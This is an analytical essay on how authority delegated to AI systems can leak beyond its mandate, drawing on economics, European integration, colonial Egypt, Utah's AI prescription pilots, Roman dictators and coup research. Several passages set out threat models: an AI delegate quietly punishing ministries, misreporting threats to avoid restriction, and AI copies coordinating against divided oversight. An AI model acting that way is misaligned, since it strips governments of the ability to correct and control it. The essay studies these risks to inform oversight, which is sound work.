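Suppose a company owns a satellite network that is worth €60 million a month more to an army than its next best arrangement. The network costs almost nothing to run, and the company can charge up to €60 million before the army leaves. The company also sells maps, which several rivals sell at cost for €20 million. If it makes the army buy its maps for €35 million, the army overpays by €15 million and will agree only if the price of the network falls to €45 million. The company's profit is €60 million either way.

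The same arithmetic applies if the demand is political. Say the company wants the government to drop an export rule, and dropping it would do €10 million of harm a month. To get the concession, the company would have to cut its price by €10 million, to €50 million, so it would pay as much for the concession as anyone else would have had to.

In the 1950s, Aaron Director and other University of Chicago economists developed this argument about tying, in which a company sells one product only to customers who also buy another. They concluded that the company can collect only one monopoly profit. Wagner (1988) reached a similar conclusion about states in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*. Unequal dependence does not by itself give the less dependent state political influence. That state gets a political concession only if both sides would rather trade economic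 benefits for it than bargain over economic benefits alone, and this preference does not depend on how unequal the dependence is. A large state that sets its tariffs to gain as much as possible from trade therefore has no influence left to use for political ends.

The argument is sound on its own assumptions, but it allows more leakage than it seems to. The army needs the network every month, so each month the company can accept a lower price in exchange for a concession. And an owner who cares strongly about a war may willingly give up a lot of money to influence it.

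It also assumes that the company's rivals stay in business. Michael Whinston dropped that assumption in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990). Suppose 1,200 customers buy maps, 700 of them also need the satellite network, and a rival map-maker needs 600 customers to cover its costs. If the company sells the network only together with its own maps, the rival has 500 customers left and closes. The company can then raise the price of maps for those 500 as well. In Whinston's model the company generally has to commit to the tie, for example by building it into the product, or the rival will expect it to give up as soon as the tie becomes costly. Whinston also found that if customers couldn't use maps without the network, the company would have no reason to exclude rival map-makers, because good, cheap maps would make the network more valuable.

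An AI delegate could have this effect without anyone intending it. Suppose the freight system includes trade forecasts with every timetable at no charge. Ministries stop using the national statistics office's forecasts, and the finance ministry closes the unit that made them. The ministries now depend on the system for forecasts as well as trains, and it has used up none of its leverage.

Price regulation is an even more important exception. If the law caps the price of the satellite company's network at €25 million, the army gains €35 million a month by staying, and the company can collect that gain elsewhere. It can insist that the army buy its maps for €55 million, €35 million more than they cost, and so still collect its full €60 million. Or it can demand political concessions that cost the government up to €35 million, without lowering the price of the network.

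The US government accused the telephone company AT&T of something similar in a 1974 lawsuit. Regulators controlled AT&T's local charges, and the government alleged that the company used its local lines to hold back competitors in long-distance calls and equipment. AT&T gave up its local companies in 1984 to settle the case.

A delegate with a limited mandate is usually like the regulated company. If the freight system may not charge for its services, the ministries keep the whole benefit, and they would still be better off with the system after making concessions worth nearly that much. Similarly, the ECB could not charge Ireland anything close to what its emergency loans were worth to the country in 2010, so Ireland still had a great deal to lose when the Bank set its conditions.

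The comparison holds only if the delegate can refuse to serve. Laws can forbid refusal, as they often do for regulated companies, but a duty to serve equally well is hard to enforce. If the trade ministry's containers arrive two days late after a disagreement about quotas, it may be hard to tell whether the system is punishing the ministry or a storm delayed the shipment.

The regulated company also wants something outside its market. An AI system may not, but a minister cannot be sure of that. Suppose the system is worth €60 million a month to the ministry, and the minister thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of losing all of this by defying its recommendation on quotas. The expected loss is €6 million a month, so the minister will sensibly follow any recommendation that costs less than that, which is another example of an anticipated reaction.

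A government could reduce the system's unused leverage by letting it charge the ministries what its services are worth. But the system would then have its own revenue, and the East India Company used revenue of its own to escape its limits.

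## How a mandate grows with everyone's consent

Once parliament has put the freight system in charge of import quotas, the system doesn't need leverage over them. Parliament may have a good reason for each expansion of the mandate. The expansions still matter to anyone planning to delegate in stages, because a government that meant to hand over one domain could find years later that it has handed over most of them.

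Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution. A constitution gives the system one limited job, such as checking that states comply with treaties, and leaves every other power with national and local bodies. Rost describes three ways this mandate could grow. Legislatures that see the system doing its job well may vote to give it others. In a crisis, it may act beyond its mandate, and if the action works, people will probably approve it afterwards. And because the boundaries between domains are unclear, a system that is good at spotting connections can justify acting in a neighbouring domain on the grounds that this helps it do its own job.

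None of these routes requires bad intentions, since Rost assumes that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate. The usual restraint on higher authorities is subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs at the lowest level able to make it effectively. It offers little protection here, because the system could show that it would handle almost any question better than the lower level. Rost adds that central banks, regulators and international organisations already grow beyond what their creators intended, even though they have no such advantage in ability.

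### Europe after coal and steel

In 1951 six European governments agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a new body, the High Authority. The political scientist Ernst Haas studied its early years in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) and argued that integrating one sector creates pressure to integrate others. He called this spillover, which is different from the military spillover that Art described.

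Later writers distinguished three forms of spillover. Functional spillover happens because sectors depend on one another. The six governments had abolished tariffs on coal, but their railways still charged for coal that crossed a border as if it had made two separate journeys, which made foreign coal more expensive. A common market in coal therefore needed common rules for railway charges, and the governments agreed on them in 1955.

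Political spillover happens when parties, unions and businesses begin to want more from the new institution. West Germany's Social Democrats voted against the coal and steel treaty but supported the much broader European Economic Community five years later. In cultivated spillover, the institution's own officials encourage its growth, often by putting together a deal that offers each government something. The European Commission did this around 1990 by arguing that a single market would not deliver its full benefits without a single currency.

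An AI system that ran freight would encounter the functional form almost at once, because it could not run the ports well if customs officers took four days to open a container. It could also produce the cultivated form without any ambition, if a minister asked how to shorten delays and it truthfully answered that customs was the bottleneck.

Europe's common institutions gained a great deal of authority. The Treaty of Rome extended integration to most of the economy in 1957, and the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 provided for the single currency. Every member state had to ratify each treaty, so this growth had about as much formal consent as possible.

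The members could also refuse. In May 1952 the same six governments signed a treaty to create a European Defence Community with a common army, but the French National Assembly rejected it in August 1954 by 319 votes to 264. Sharing an army with Germany nine years after the war was much harder to accept than sharing control of coal, and the High Authority's work on coal did little to change that. Haas later conceded that he had underestimated national leaders such as Charles de Gaulle, whose government boycotted the European Economic Community's main meetings from mid-1965 until January 1966.

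Courts can also refuse to let a mandate grow. In 1998 the European Union banned nearly all tobacco advertising. The treaties did not allow it to harmonise national health laws, so it relied on its power to remove obstacles to trade within the single market. Germany sued, and the European Court of Justice annulled the ban in October 2000. The Court found that banning cigarette advertisements on café ashtrays and parasols did not help trade. If any difference between national laws could justify European legislation, the power would have no limit. But in 2003 the Union passed a narrower ban covering newspapers, radio and the internet, which the Court upheld.

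National parliaments have a weaker check. If parliaments with a third of the votes object within eight weeks that a proposal breaches subsidiarity, the Commission has to review it. Rost describes the first successful use of this "yellow card" in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposed law on the right to collective action, which includes strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal without accepting their objection, saying that the proposal lacked support among governments. The Commission could have gone ahead, and Rost thinks it withdrew only because the politics already favoured withdrawal.

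European integration shows that success in one domain can create pressure to extend a mandate, but that this pressure may achieve nothing when the principals care strongly about the next domain. The case is unusually favourable to Haas's argument because the founders wanted integration to spread. The 1950 declaration that launched the coal and steel plan called it "a first step in the federation of Europe".

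### From food deliveries to combat

Newspapers began using the phrase "mission creep" in 1993, in reports on the United Nations operation in Somalia. The country was in a famine and a civil war, and militias were stealing the food that aid agencies brought in. In September 1992 the UN sent 500 Pakistani soldiers to guard the deliveries, but the militias kept them pinned down at Mogadishu's airport.

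On 3 December the Security Council authorised a much larger, American-led force to use "all necessary means" to make relief work safe. It grew to about 37,000 troops and soon opened the main roads. The UN's secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, also wanted it to disarm the militias. The Americans, who hoped to leave within months, refused to take on general disarmament.

In March 1993 the Council gave that job to a new force under UN command, and also asked it to help Somalis rebuild their police and political institutions. The new force was weaker than the one it replaced in May. On 5 June militiamen killed 24 Pakistani soldiers after an inspection of a weapons store belonging to the faction leader Mohamed Farah Aidid. The next day the Council called for the arrest of those responsible. The UN's representative offered a $25,000 reward for Aidid, and in August American special forces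 arrived to hunt for him. On 3 October a raid on his lieutenants in Mogadishu turned into a battle that killed 18 American soldiers and hundreds of Somalis.

Within ten months of the December vote, the job had changed from protecting food to fighting one side in a civil war. Somalia only partly fits Rost's crisis route, in which the delegate acts first and the principal approves afterwards, much as the English Crown approved the East India Company's use of force in 1661. In Somalia, the Security Council voted for each extension before the troops acted on it. The crisis mattered because it left the Council little time. Its members had one day to decide how to respond to the killing of 24 peacekeepers, and they could vote without considering whether they would have accepted a war with Aidid to deliver food.

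The mandate also shrank quickly. Four days after the battle, President Clinton announced that American troops would leave by the end of March 1994. In November the Council told the UN force to suspend its attempts to arrest Aidid's associates, and in February it dropped forcible disarmament. Crises can therefore narrow a mandate as well as widen it, depending on how the intervention turns out. Rost is concerned with a delegate so capable that its interventions usually succeed, and such a delegate would seldom give its principal a reason to reconsider the mandate.

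### How Egypt's debts led to an occupation

In April 1876 Egypt stopped paying its foreign debts. In May its ruler, the khedive Ismail, set up a debt commission with European members, the Caisse de la Dette Publique. Its domain was repayment, which meant collecting certain revenues and paying his creditors.

But Egypt's ability to repay depended on how much tax it raised and what else it spent. In November another agreement added two controllers, an Englishman to supervise revenue and a Frenchman to supervise the accounts. In 1878 a mostly European commission of inquiry blamed the country's problems on Ismail's personal control of the state. He then accepted a cabinet with an English finance minister, Charles Rivers Wilson, and a French minister of public works, Ernest-Gabriel de Blignières.

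The army was expensive, so the new cabinet put about 2,500 officers on half pay. In February 1879 a crowd of officers attacked Wilson and the prime minister in the street. Ismail used the unrest to dismiss his European ministers, and in June the Ottoman sultan, his overlord, deposed him at the urging of Britain and France. Under his son Tewfik the controllers returned with the right to attend cabinet meetings. A law of 1880 reserved some revenues for the debt and limited the government's other spending.

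In September 1881 Colonel Ahmed Urabi led troops to the palace to demand a new cabinet, a parliament and a larger army. The chamber that met in December claimed the right to vote on the part of the budget that did not go to creditors. The controllers objected because a chamber that spent too much on soldiers might later be unable to pay the debt. Britain and France backed the khedive, which strengthened his opponents, and Urabi became war minister in February 1882. In July the British fleet bombarded Alexandria, and in September the British army defeated Urabi and occupied the country, where British troops stayed until 1956.

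Each step was plausibly connected to the one before. The original mandate aimed at a result, repayment, and almost everything a state does affects its ability to repay, so the list of decisions needed to secure repayment could keep growing. A government would create the same problem by telling an AI system to maximise long-run growth or keep hospital waiting times below a month.

Debt does not explain everything, though. Ismail agreed to the early steps mainly because he needed his creditors, so his dependence on them helped the mandate grow, as did its unclear boundary. The historians Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher argued in *Africa and the Victorians* (1961) that Britain invaded chiefly to protect the Suez Canal, its route to India. Others give more weight to British investments.

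Control of debt did not always lead to control of the government. In 1881 the Ottoman Empire assigned several revenues, including those from salt, stamps and spirits, to an administration that its foreign creditors ran. This body came to employ more people than the Ottoman finance ministry, but it never took over the cabinet. One reason may be that it collected a fixed list of revenues and was not responsible for balancing the budget. Another is that the European powers would have resisted any attempt by one of them to occupy Constantinople.

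### Organisations that stay small, and agencies that refuse

Cases of mandate growth are easy to find because historians write less about organisations that do the same job for a century. *A Theory of International Organization* (2019), by the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Gary Marks, gives a more balanced picture by tracking which of 25 policy fields each of 76 international organisations covered between 1950 and 2010.

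General-purpose organisations, such as the European Union and the Economic Community of West African States, serve a particular group of countries in many fields, and they tended to take on more fields over time. Task-specific organisations, such as the Universal Postal Union, mostly kept close to their original range. Hooghe and her colleagues attribute the difference to the founding agreement. Countries that see themselves as a community can leave much of the agreement open and fill it in later, whereas those that only need to exchange letters can write down what they want at the start.

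This is good evidence that mandate growth is not inevitable, but weaker evidence that a government can prevent it by drafting a narrow mandate, because governments may choose narrow mandates in fields where nobody wants a wider one. Counting policy fields also misses cases where an institution uses its power in one field to influence another. For example, the European Central Bank wrote to Berlusconi in 2011 about pensions and labour law, though its official responsibilities stayed the same.

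Some delegates don't want new tasks. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that government agencies often care more about autonomy than about size. A new task may bring rivals, hostile interest groups or work the staff do badly. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI until 1972, kept it out of drug enforcement for years, partly because he feared dealers would bribe his agents. The FBI gained shared authority over drug cases only in 1982.

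When a legislature wants to extend a human agency's mandate, the agency may resist. An AI system might not, because it has no staff who dislike the new work and its makers normally train it to help with whatever its users ask. Its supplier might hesitate because of legal liability, or might welcome each new task as a sale. If nobody on the delegate's side has a reason to refuse, any caution has to come from the principal.

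### Utah's prescription pilots

The US state of Utah is deliberately and publicly extending AI's authority in medicine. A 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to waive a state rule temporarily so that a company can test an AI product. The head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement.

Prescription renewals were the first medical task. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows Doctronic's software to process renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for medicines that a doctor or other licensed provider has already prescribed. The software may not issue new prescriptions, change treatment plans or handle controlled drugs. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, doctors review renewals soon after the system issues them,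 and in the third, they check a random sample.

A second company, Legion Health, handles renewals of psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with its system on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests, and then on more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, before the checks are reduced to a monthly sample.

These targets are demanding, but so few cases can't rule out rare mistakes. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals in the 1,250 cases, a standard statistical rule says the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,250, or about one in 400. That rate may be acceptable for a pilot, but it would mean 2,400 dangerous renewals a year in a system that handled a million.

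In October 2026 Utah went beyond prescription renewals and approved three more pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review. One lets a system from Nolla Health diagnose acne in adults and issue first prescriptions for topical treatments such as creams, but the system cannot treat severe cases or prescribe pills. The other two cover further renewals and exercise plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy. Neither had begun by 8 October, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

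Nolla's pilot also loosens its checks in stages, though accounts of the stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, doctors review prescriptions daily after the system has issued them. In the last stage, they check a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a stricter first stage, in which two doctors approve each prescription, but looser later stages, with weekly reviews followed by monthly audits of at least a tenth of cases.

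The office says it began with renewals because the task is narrow and the safety question is easy to state. It has so far excluded emergency care and patients in unstable condition, but it says that "nothing is excluded forever" and that it will require more evidence where the risk is greater. Its official policy therefore follows Rost's route of voluntary extension.

Not everyone consented to Doctronic's pilot. In April 2026 eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that the state had told them about it only after it was running. They argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement, since a patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect, and recommended suspending the programme at once. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board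 Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and pointed out that the board's role was advisory. The board has since set up a working group that comments on proposals before the office approves them.

Utah has also made some of its limits stricter. Doctronic originally needed 250 renewals in total to qualify for the second phase, and now needs 250 in each group of medicines. The office has removed two drugs from its list. A pilot can last up to twelve months, with up to two one-year extensions, and the office can end it at any time. After Doctronic's system had run for about three months, the office reported no serious safety incidents but said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

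The state gave another company, not Doctronic, the right to issue new prescriptions, for a different product and a different condition. This is not leakage, because no system used its position in renewals to obtain a role in diagnosis. But the state now lets AI make a larger share of medical decisions, and that share could keep growing even if every company stayed within its agreement.

### Should better decision-makers receive more decisions?

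Anthropic similarly expects to widen the range of actions AI systems may take on their own as trust in their values and behaviour improves, according to the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company sees giving AI systems high-stakes power that nobody can take back as a much larger step, and wants to avoid it for now.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems could eventually surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed, and should then make most high-stakes decisions. The blogger compares keeping a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, because the beginner would usually be wrong when the two disagreed.

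Adelstein does not want this to happen soon. Before people hand over most decisions, they should have strong evidence that the systems have stable preferences and are not secretly pursuing other aims. The systems should also have proved themselves on smaller jobs, such as running a company, and spent some time only advising on large ones. People could hand over more as their confidence grew.

The chess comparison is limited because people agree on what counts as winning at chess but disagree about what a health service or an army is for. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing more gives someone the right to rule. Adelstein replies that on some plausible views democratic participation matters only because it leads to good decisions, and that enormous gains could outweigh its loss. A better record in one domain can't settle this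 disagreement, because it is about what makes authority legitimate.

Whether an extension of a delegate's mandate counts as leakage depends on why the principal chose that delegate. Suppose parliament wants an AI system to select which containers customs officers open. It tests the freight system and two rivals on the same old records and appoints the one that finds the most contraband. If the freight system wins, it has earned the job. But suppose only the freight system has the records, or ministers fear that appointing a rival would cause delays at the ports. Then it got the job because it controlled freight, and the vote only formalized influence that had already leaked. Ismail's appointment of European ministers in 1878 was closer to this second case, because he could hardly refuse the people who controlled his credit.

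Even when a delegate has fully earned each extension of its authority, the extensions together may produce an outcome that nobody chose. Rost points out that a legislature can properly authorise each new delegation and still end up with little authority of its own. Adelstein is less troubled by this, noting that each generation takes over from the last without anyone deciding that it should, and few people object. But older generations give up power because they die, and a government has no such reason to give it up to AI. Adelstein also expects that some steps, such as giving AI systems control of the legal system, would still require a deliberate decision.

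If every step were an improvement after counting all its costs, the total would be an improvement too. The objection therefore holds only if the individual reviews miss some cost. Doctors' loss of skill is a likely one. Suppose doctors make the right decision on 95 renewals in 100 and an AI system on 96, so the state lets the system take over. Five years later, doctors rarely handle renewals and get only 90 right, while a cheaper version of the system gets 92. Reviewers who compare the two will approve the cheaper version, even though patients are worse off than they were before the first pilot.

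There is some evidence that skills do fade in this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent of the time afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

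Utah could avoid the problem with renewals by comparing every new version with what doctors achieved before the first pilot. It would be harder to set a baseline for how many decisions people should keep in total. The reviewers of an acne pilot have no reason to consider that total, because their job is to decide whether the system can treat acne safely. Utah's legislature is better placed to consider it, since the office must report to legislators every year on all the agreements in force, in medicine and elsewhere. To judge whether the state could still reverse those agreements, legislators would also need to know how many doctors could take the work back.

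## Armed force: when delegated command became rule, and when it did not

Utah's legislature can end a medical pilot program by passing a law, because officials and courts will enforce it. A government that wants to take command away from its army may have only the army to enforce the order. That makes military command the hardest test of whether delegated power can be confined to one domain.

The political scientist Peter Feaver set out the problem in *The Civil-Military Problematique* (1996). A country wants armed forces strong enough to do anything civilians ask and obedient enough to do only what civilians authorise. But a force strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to rule it. Looking back on that article in *Right or Wrong?* (2025), Feaver still treats this as the field's central concern.

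In Kokotajlo's terms, almost every country with a capable army has handed over trust, since its safety depends on the soldiers choosing not to turn on it. Most have not handed over decisions. A coup is an open seizure of power rather than a leakage of delegated authority, but an army capable of a coup also has leverage that it can use without staging one.

### Why a strong enemy can keep an army loyal

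McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a general who seizes power must then face the same enemy the ruler did. In their account, the usual view overlooks this when it holds that a more dangerous enemy makes a coup more likely because the ruler has to build a stronger army to meet it.

In their model, a ruler chooses a general and decides how strong an army to give him. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever ends up in charge fights the enemy, which may be a foreign state or a rebel movement. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the two sides' combined strength. The army has strength S, the enemy has strength T, and the ruler's own guard has strength 1. The general's present position is worth b, on a scale from 0 (death or prison) to 1 (ruling in person), and attempting a coup reduces his payoff by c. His expected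 payoff is b × S/(S + T) if he stays loyal and S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c if he attempts a coup.

Suppose b is 0.4, c is 0.1 and the army has strength 3, so that a coup would succeed three times in four. Against an enemy that also has strength 3, the general has an even chance of winning. Loyalty is then worth 0.2 to him and a coup 0.275, so he rebels. Against an enemy with strength 12, he would win one time in five. Loyalty is then worth 0.08 and a coup 0.05, so he stays loyal. A stronger enemy makes both options worse, but the cost of the coup stays the same and eventually outweighs the gain from rebelling.

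In the model, a ruler who knows that the enemy's strength is 3 can prevent the coup by cutting the army's strength to about 1.9, which lowers its chance of winning the war from 50 per cent to 39. A ruler who knows the enemy's strength always accepts a lower chance of winning when that is needed to prevent a coup, so coups never happen under such a ruler.

Coups can happen when only the general knows how strong the enemy is. If the enemy's strength is 12, the ruler can let the army grow to 4 and the general will stay loyal. But if she believes it is 12 and it is actually 3, he will use that army against her. An army of 1.9 would keep him loyal in either case, but it would reduce his chance of beating the stronger enemy from 25 per cent to 14. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups come from uncertainty about the threat, not from the threat itself. They also reject the common claim that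 rulers who fear coups should hire mediocre generals. In their model the ruler pays for weapons but not for competence, so she does better with the best general available and a smaller army.

The result depends on the general having to fight the same enemy after taking power. It is less reassuring if he can make peace with the enemy, or if the war ends. The article's online supplement, *Appendix C*, points out that a general kept loyal by the threat may rebel once he has defeated it. Armies can also be disloyal without staging a coup. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* notes that they can decline to defend a ruler against an uprising, and that competent armies have little reason to save a ruler because they often survive the change of regime intact.

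How much of this would apply to an AI commander depends on what it wants. The general stays loyal because he fears dying in a war he cannot win, and an AI system may have no such fear. The problem of hidden information seems more likely to apply. A system that ran a country's air defences would probably also supply the estimates of what might attack the country. According to the appendix, armies have a reason to misreport threats when an honest report would lead the ruler to restrict the army, and rulers respond by setting up rival intelligence services. Rost worries that a far more capable AI would reverse the usual relationship by understanding its principal much better than the principal understood it.

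### Dictators who went home

The Roman Republic repeatedly gave one man supreme command in an emergency, and for about three centuries it got the command back. Two consuls headed the government for a year at a time, and one of them would name a dictator for a stated task, normally at the Senate's request. The task was often a war, but it could be holding an election while the consuls were away, or hammering a ritual nail into a temple wall to end a plague. The dictator outranked the consuls, who stayed in office. He was supposed to resign when he finished the task, and could serve at most six months.

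Roman tradition records more than seventy dictators between about 500 and 202 BC. The most famous, Cincinnatus, is said to have left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day. That story is probably part legend, but better-documented dictators behaved the same way. In 216 BC, after the battle of Cannae had killed many senators, Marcus Fabius Buteo became dictator only to fill the empty seats. He enrolled 177 new senators and resigned at once.

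One dictator tried to widen his mandate. According to the historian Livy, Lucius Manlius took office in 363 BC to hammer in the nail, then began conscripting men for a war he wanted to fight. The tribunes, who could veto other officials' acts on behalf of ordinary citizens, all opposed him. He resigned, and a tribune prosecuted him the following year.

After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictator for 120 years. Their wars had moved to Spain, Greece and Asia, where a dictator's six-month term was barely long enough to arrive and start fighting. The Senate instead extended the commands of consuls and other officials after their year in office, sometimes for several years.

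In 88 BC the consul Lucius Cornelius Sulla was about to lead an army east when a popular assembly transferred the command to his rival Marius. Sulla appealed to his soldiers, who reportedly feared that Marius would take other men and leave them without the plunder. All but one of his senior officers abandoned him, but the soldiers followed him to Rome and captured it. After the eastern war he returned with a veteran army, won a civil war, and in 82 BC became dictator, with no time limit, to make laws and reorganise the state. He had hundreds of opponents killed, rewrote the constitution, and resigned within three years.

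Julius Caesar received a five-year command in Gaul in 58 BC, which a later law extended by another five. His army grew from four legions to about ten, and he paid for much of it with what he took from the Gauls. When the Senate ordered him to give up the army in January 49 BC, he invaded Italy. His first dictatorship, later that year, looked traditional because he held elections and resigned after eleven days, but he was himself elected consul in those elections. He became dictator again in 48, for ten years in 46, and for life in early 44, weeks before a group of senators killed him.

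Sulla and Caesar already controlled Rome by force when they became dictators. They had built that force in provincial commands, to which the dictatorship's six-month limit did not apply. Their rule was therefore not a case of the traditional dictatorship gradually escaping its limits. Mark Antony had the office abolished after Caesar's death, but Caesar's heir Octavian still became sole ruler without ever being dictator.

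A citizen who fought near home for a summer had a farm to return to and might never serve under the same general again. By Sulla's time, many soldiers spent years overseas and relied on their general for plunder and, after discharge, for land, which the Senate was reluctant to provide. But long commands and grateful soldiers did not make rebellion inevitable. Pompey returned from the east in 62 BC with a victorious army and disbanded it, though the Senate then held up the land he had promised his men. Soldiers also did not always stay loyal to a long-serving commander. After Lucullus had led his army in the east for about six years, it refused to follow him any further.

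### From catching fugitives to governing Japan

In Japan a military commission did become a government, and the emperor kept appointing the people who held it. The warrior leader Minamoto no Yoritomo rebelled in 1180 against the Taira family, which dominated the imperial court in Kyoto. He set up his headquarters far to the east, in Kamakura, and began confirming his followers' rights to land without asking the court. In 1183 the court recognised his control of the eastern provinces in return for his help restoring the income of estate owners there.

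His forces destroyed the Taira in 1185. Later that year, according to the shogunate's own chronicle, the court let him appoint constables to the provinces and stewards to private estates so that he could catch his half-brother Yoshitsune and other fugitives. Constables dealt with rebellion and murder, while stewards policed the estates and collected their taxes, keeping a share. The historian Jeffrey Mass argued that constables became a regular office only in the 1190s, so the chronicle may make a gradual process look like a single decision.

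The stewards stayed on after the fugitives soon ceased to matter. Only Kamakura could dismiss a steward, so when one kept too much of the harvest, the estate's owner, often a noble or a temple in Kyoto, took the complaint there. Kamakura thus became a court for disputes that had nothing to do with war. Owners went without being threatened, because they needed judgments that someone would enforce.

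Yoritomo also acted before he had permission. In 1189 he invaded the north although the court had declined to authorise the campaign, and the court approved it once he had won. In 1192 it made him shogun, a title earlier courts had given to generals fighting on the northern frontier.

The court tried to take back its authority in 1221, when the retired emperor Go-Toba declared the shogunate's regent an outlaw. Kamakura's army captured Kyoto within about a month. The shogunate exiled three retired emperors, replaced the reigning one, and put new stewards on thousands of confiscated estates. From then on it had a decisive say in who became emperor. Anyone applying Kokotajlo's test to the succession would have had to study the warriors in Kamakura rather than the courtiers in Kyoto.

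Even then, the court still granted ranks, judged many disputes and governed much of central Japan. The shogunate's law code of 1232 left the court's law in place. The shoguns themselves lost power much as the emperors had. From the early thirteenth century the Hōjō family ruled as regents, on behalf of shoguns who were sometimes small children.

Japanese emperors kept appointing shoguns, with interruptions, until the nineteenth century, which is good evidence that formal authority can survive for centuries after most of the power has gone. The case is weaker evidence that a limited military mandate will grow by itself, because Yoritomo had an army and a territory before he had a commission. The court was partly legalising power that it could not prevent him from holding.

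### How often armies try

Famous generals are a poor guide to how armies usually behave. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government. These attempts took place in 94 states, and 227 of them (49.7 per cent) succeeded, meaning that the coup's leaders held power for at least seven days.

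VOA's *Coups in Africa*, which used the same data, counted 492 coup attempts worldwide by October 2023, 245 of them successful. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) gives 111 successful coups in Africa by the end of 2025, two more than VOA reported. Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and they expect to revise the whole dataset substantially. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses a broader definition and lists 472 successful and 408 failed coups from 1945 to early 2026.

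About half of coup attempts succeed, but an average army would not necessarily have an even chance, because, as the working paper *coups and regimes* points out, plotters usually wait until the odds look good. The paper records attempts in about 4 per cent of more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). Roughly half the world's states had no attempt between 1950 and 2010. Some are new or have no army, but many have had large armies throughout.

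These figures leave out most leakage. In 1959, military pressure forced the cabinet of Argentina's President Arturo Frondizi to resign, but Powell and Thyne exclude the episode because Frondizi himself stayed in office. They also exclude a Thai general's blunt advice to the prime minister to step down in 2008, because giving advice was legal. An army that has never attempted a coup may still have had great influence over who governs.

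The data also seem to conflict with McMahon and Slantchev's model, in which a serious threat should keep armies loyal. Powell told VOA that countries fighting insurgencies are disproportionately likely to have coups. Niger suggests one way to reconcile the two. General Abdourahamane Tchiani seized power there in 2023, blaming the elected president for failing to contain jihadist groups, and the violence then grew worse. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) reports that the rebels of August 2026 included frontline soldiers, and that a junior officer had confronted a senior member of the junta the year before over how it was running the war. The men at the front and the rulers in the capital apparently had very different ideas of the threat, which is the condition under which the model predicts coups.

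### Officers who accept being overruled

Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that professional officers, who see war as their expertise and politics as someone else's, will stay out of politics, and that civilians should therefore leave them to run military matters. In April 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly challenged his policy of keeping the Korean War limited. MacArthur was extremely popular and thought Truman was wrong, but he handed over his command.

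Samuel Finer objected in *The Man on Horseback* (1962) that professional officers may come to believe they serve the nation and not the government of the day. Chile's army had a strong reputation for professionalism and had mostly kept out of politics for four decades when it overthrew President Salvador Allende in 1973. In the abstract of his 2025 article, Feaver says that thirty years of American experience showed how important norms are, and how much strain the norm that civilians have "the right to be wrong" puts on officers.

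An AI system would need the same norm, and would have to stop when ordered even if it expected that stopping would lose a battle. Its developers can train it for this directly. But officers also have careers, pensions and colleagues to lose, and people can judge an army's norms from how it behaved in earlier crises. A model replaced after a few months will have no such record, and even forty years of good behaviour can mislead, as it did in Chile.

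### Forces that watch one another

Many rulers keep a presidential guard or a militarised police force outside the army's command. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that coups are less likely to succeed against such rulers (Duck of Minerva, *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*). In December 2025, Benin's presidential guard helped stop an attempted coup, with support from regional partners (allAfrica, 2025).

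A guard can also overthrow the leader it protects. Tchiani commanded Niger's presidential guard when he overthrew the president. Three years later the guard retook an air base from mutineers who were trying to remove Tchiani, according to allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026). allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026) reports Russia's claim that its troops helped, so the guard may not have acted alone. In Madagascar, the elite unit that helped Andry Rajoelina take power in 2009 backed the protesters who drove him out in 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel*. Rival forces can also fight each other. The paramilitary attack on Sudan's army in April 2023, which Powell and Thyne class as a coup attempt, started a war.

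Dividing the armed forces works largely because plotters cannot know what the other units will do, and asking them risks exposure. Two copies of one AI model, one commanding the army and the other the guard, might predict each other's choices without communicating. A government would be safer with systems that have different developers and training, or with one of the forces left under human command.

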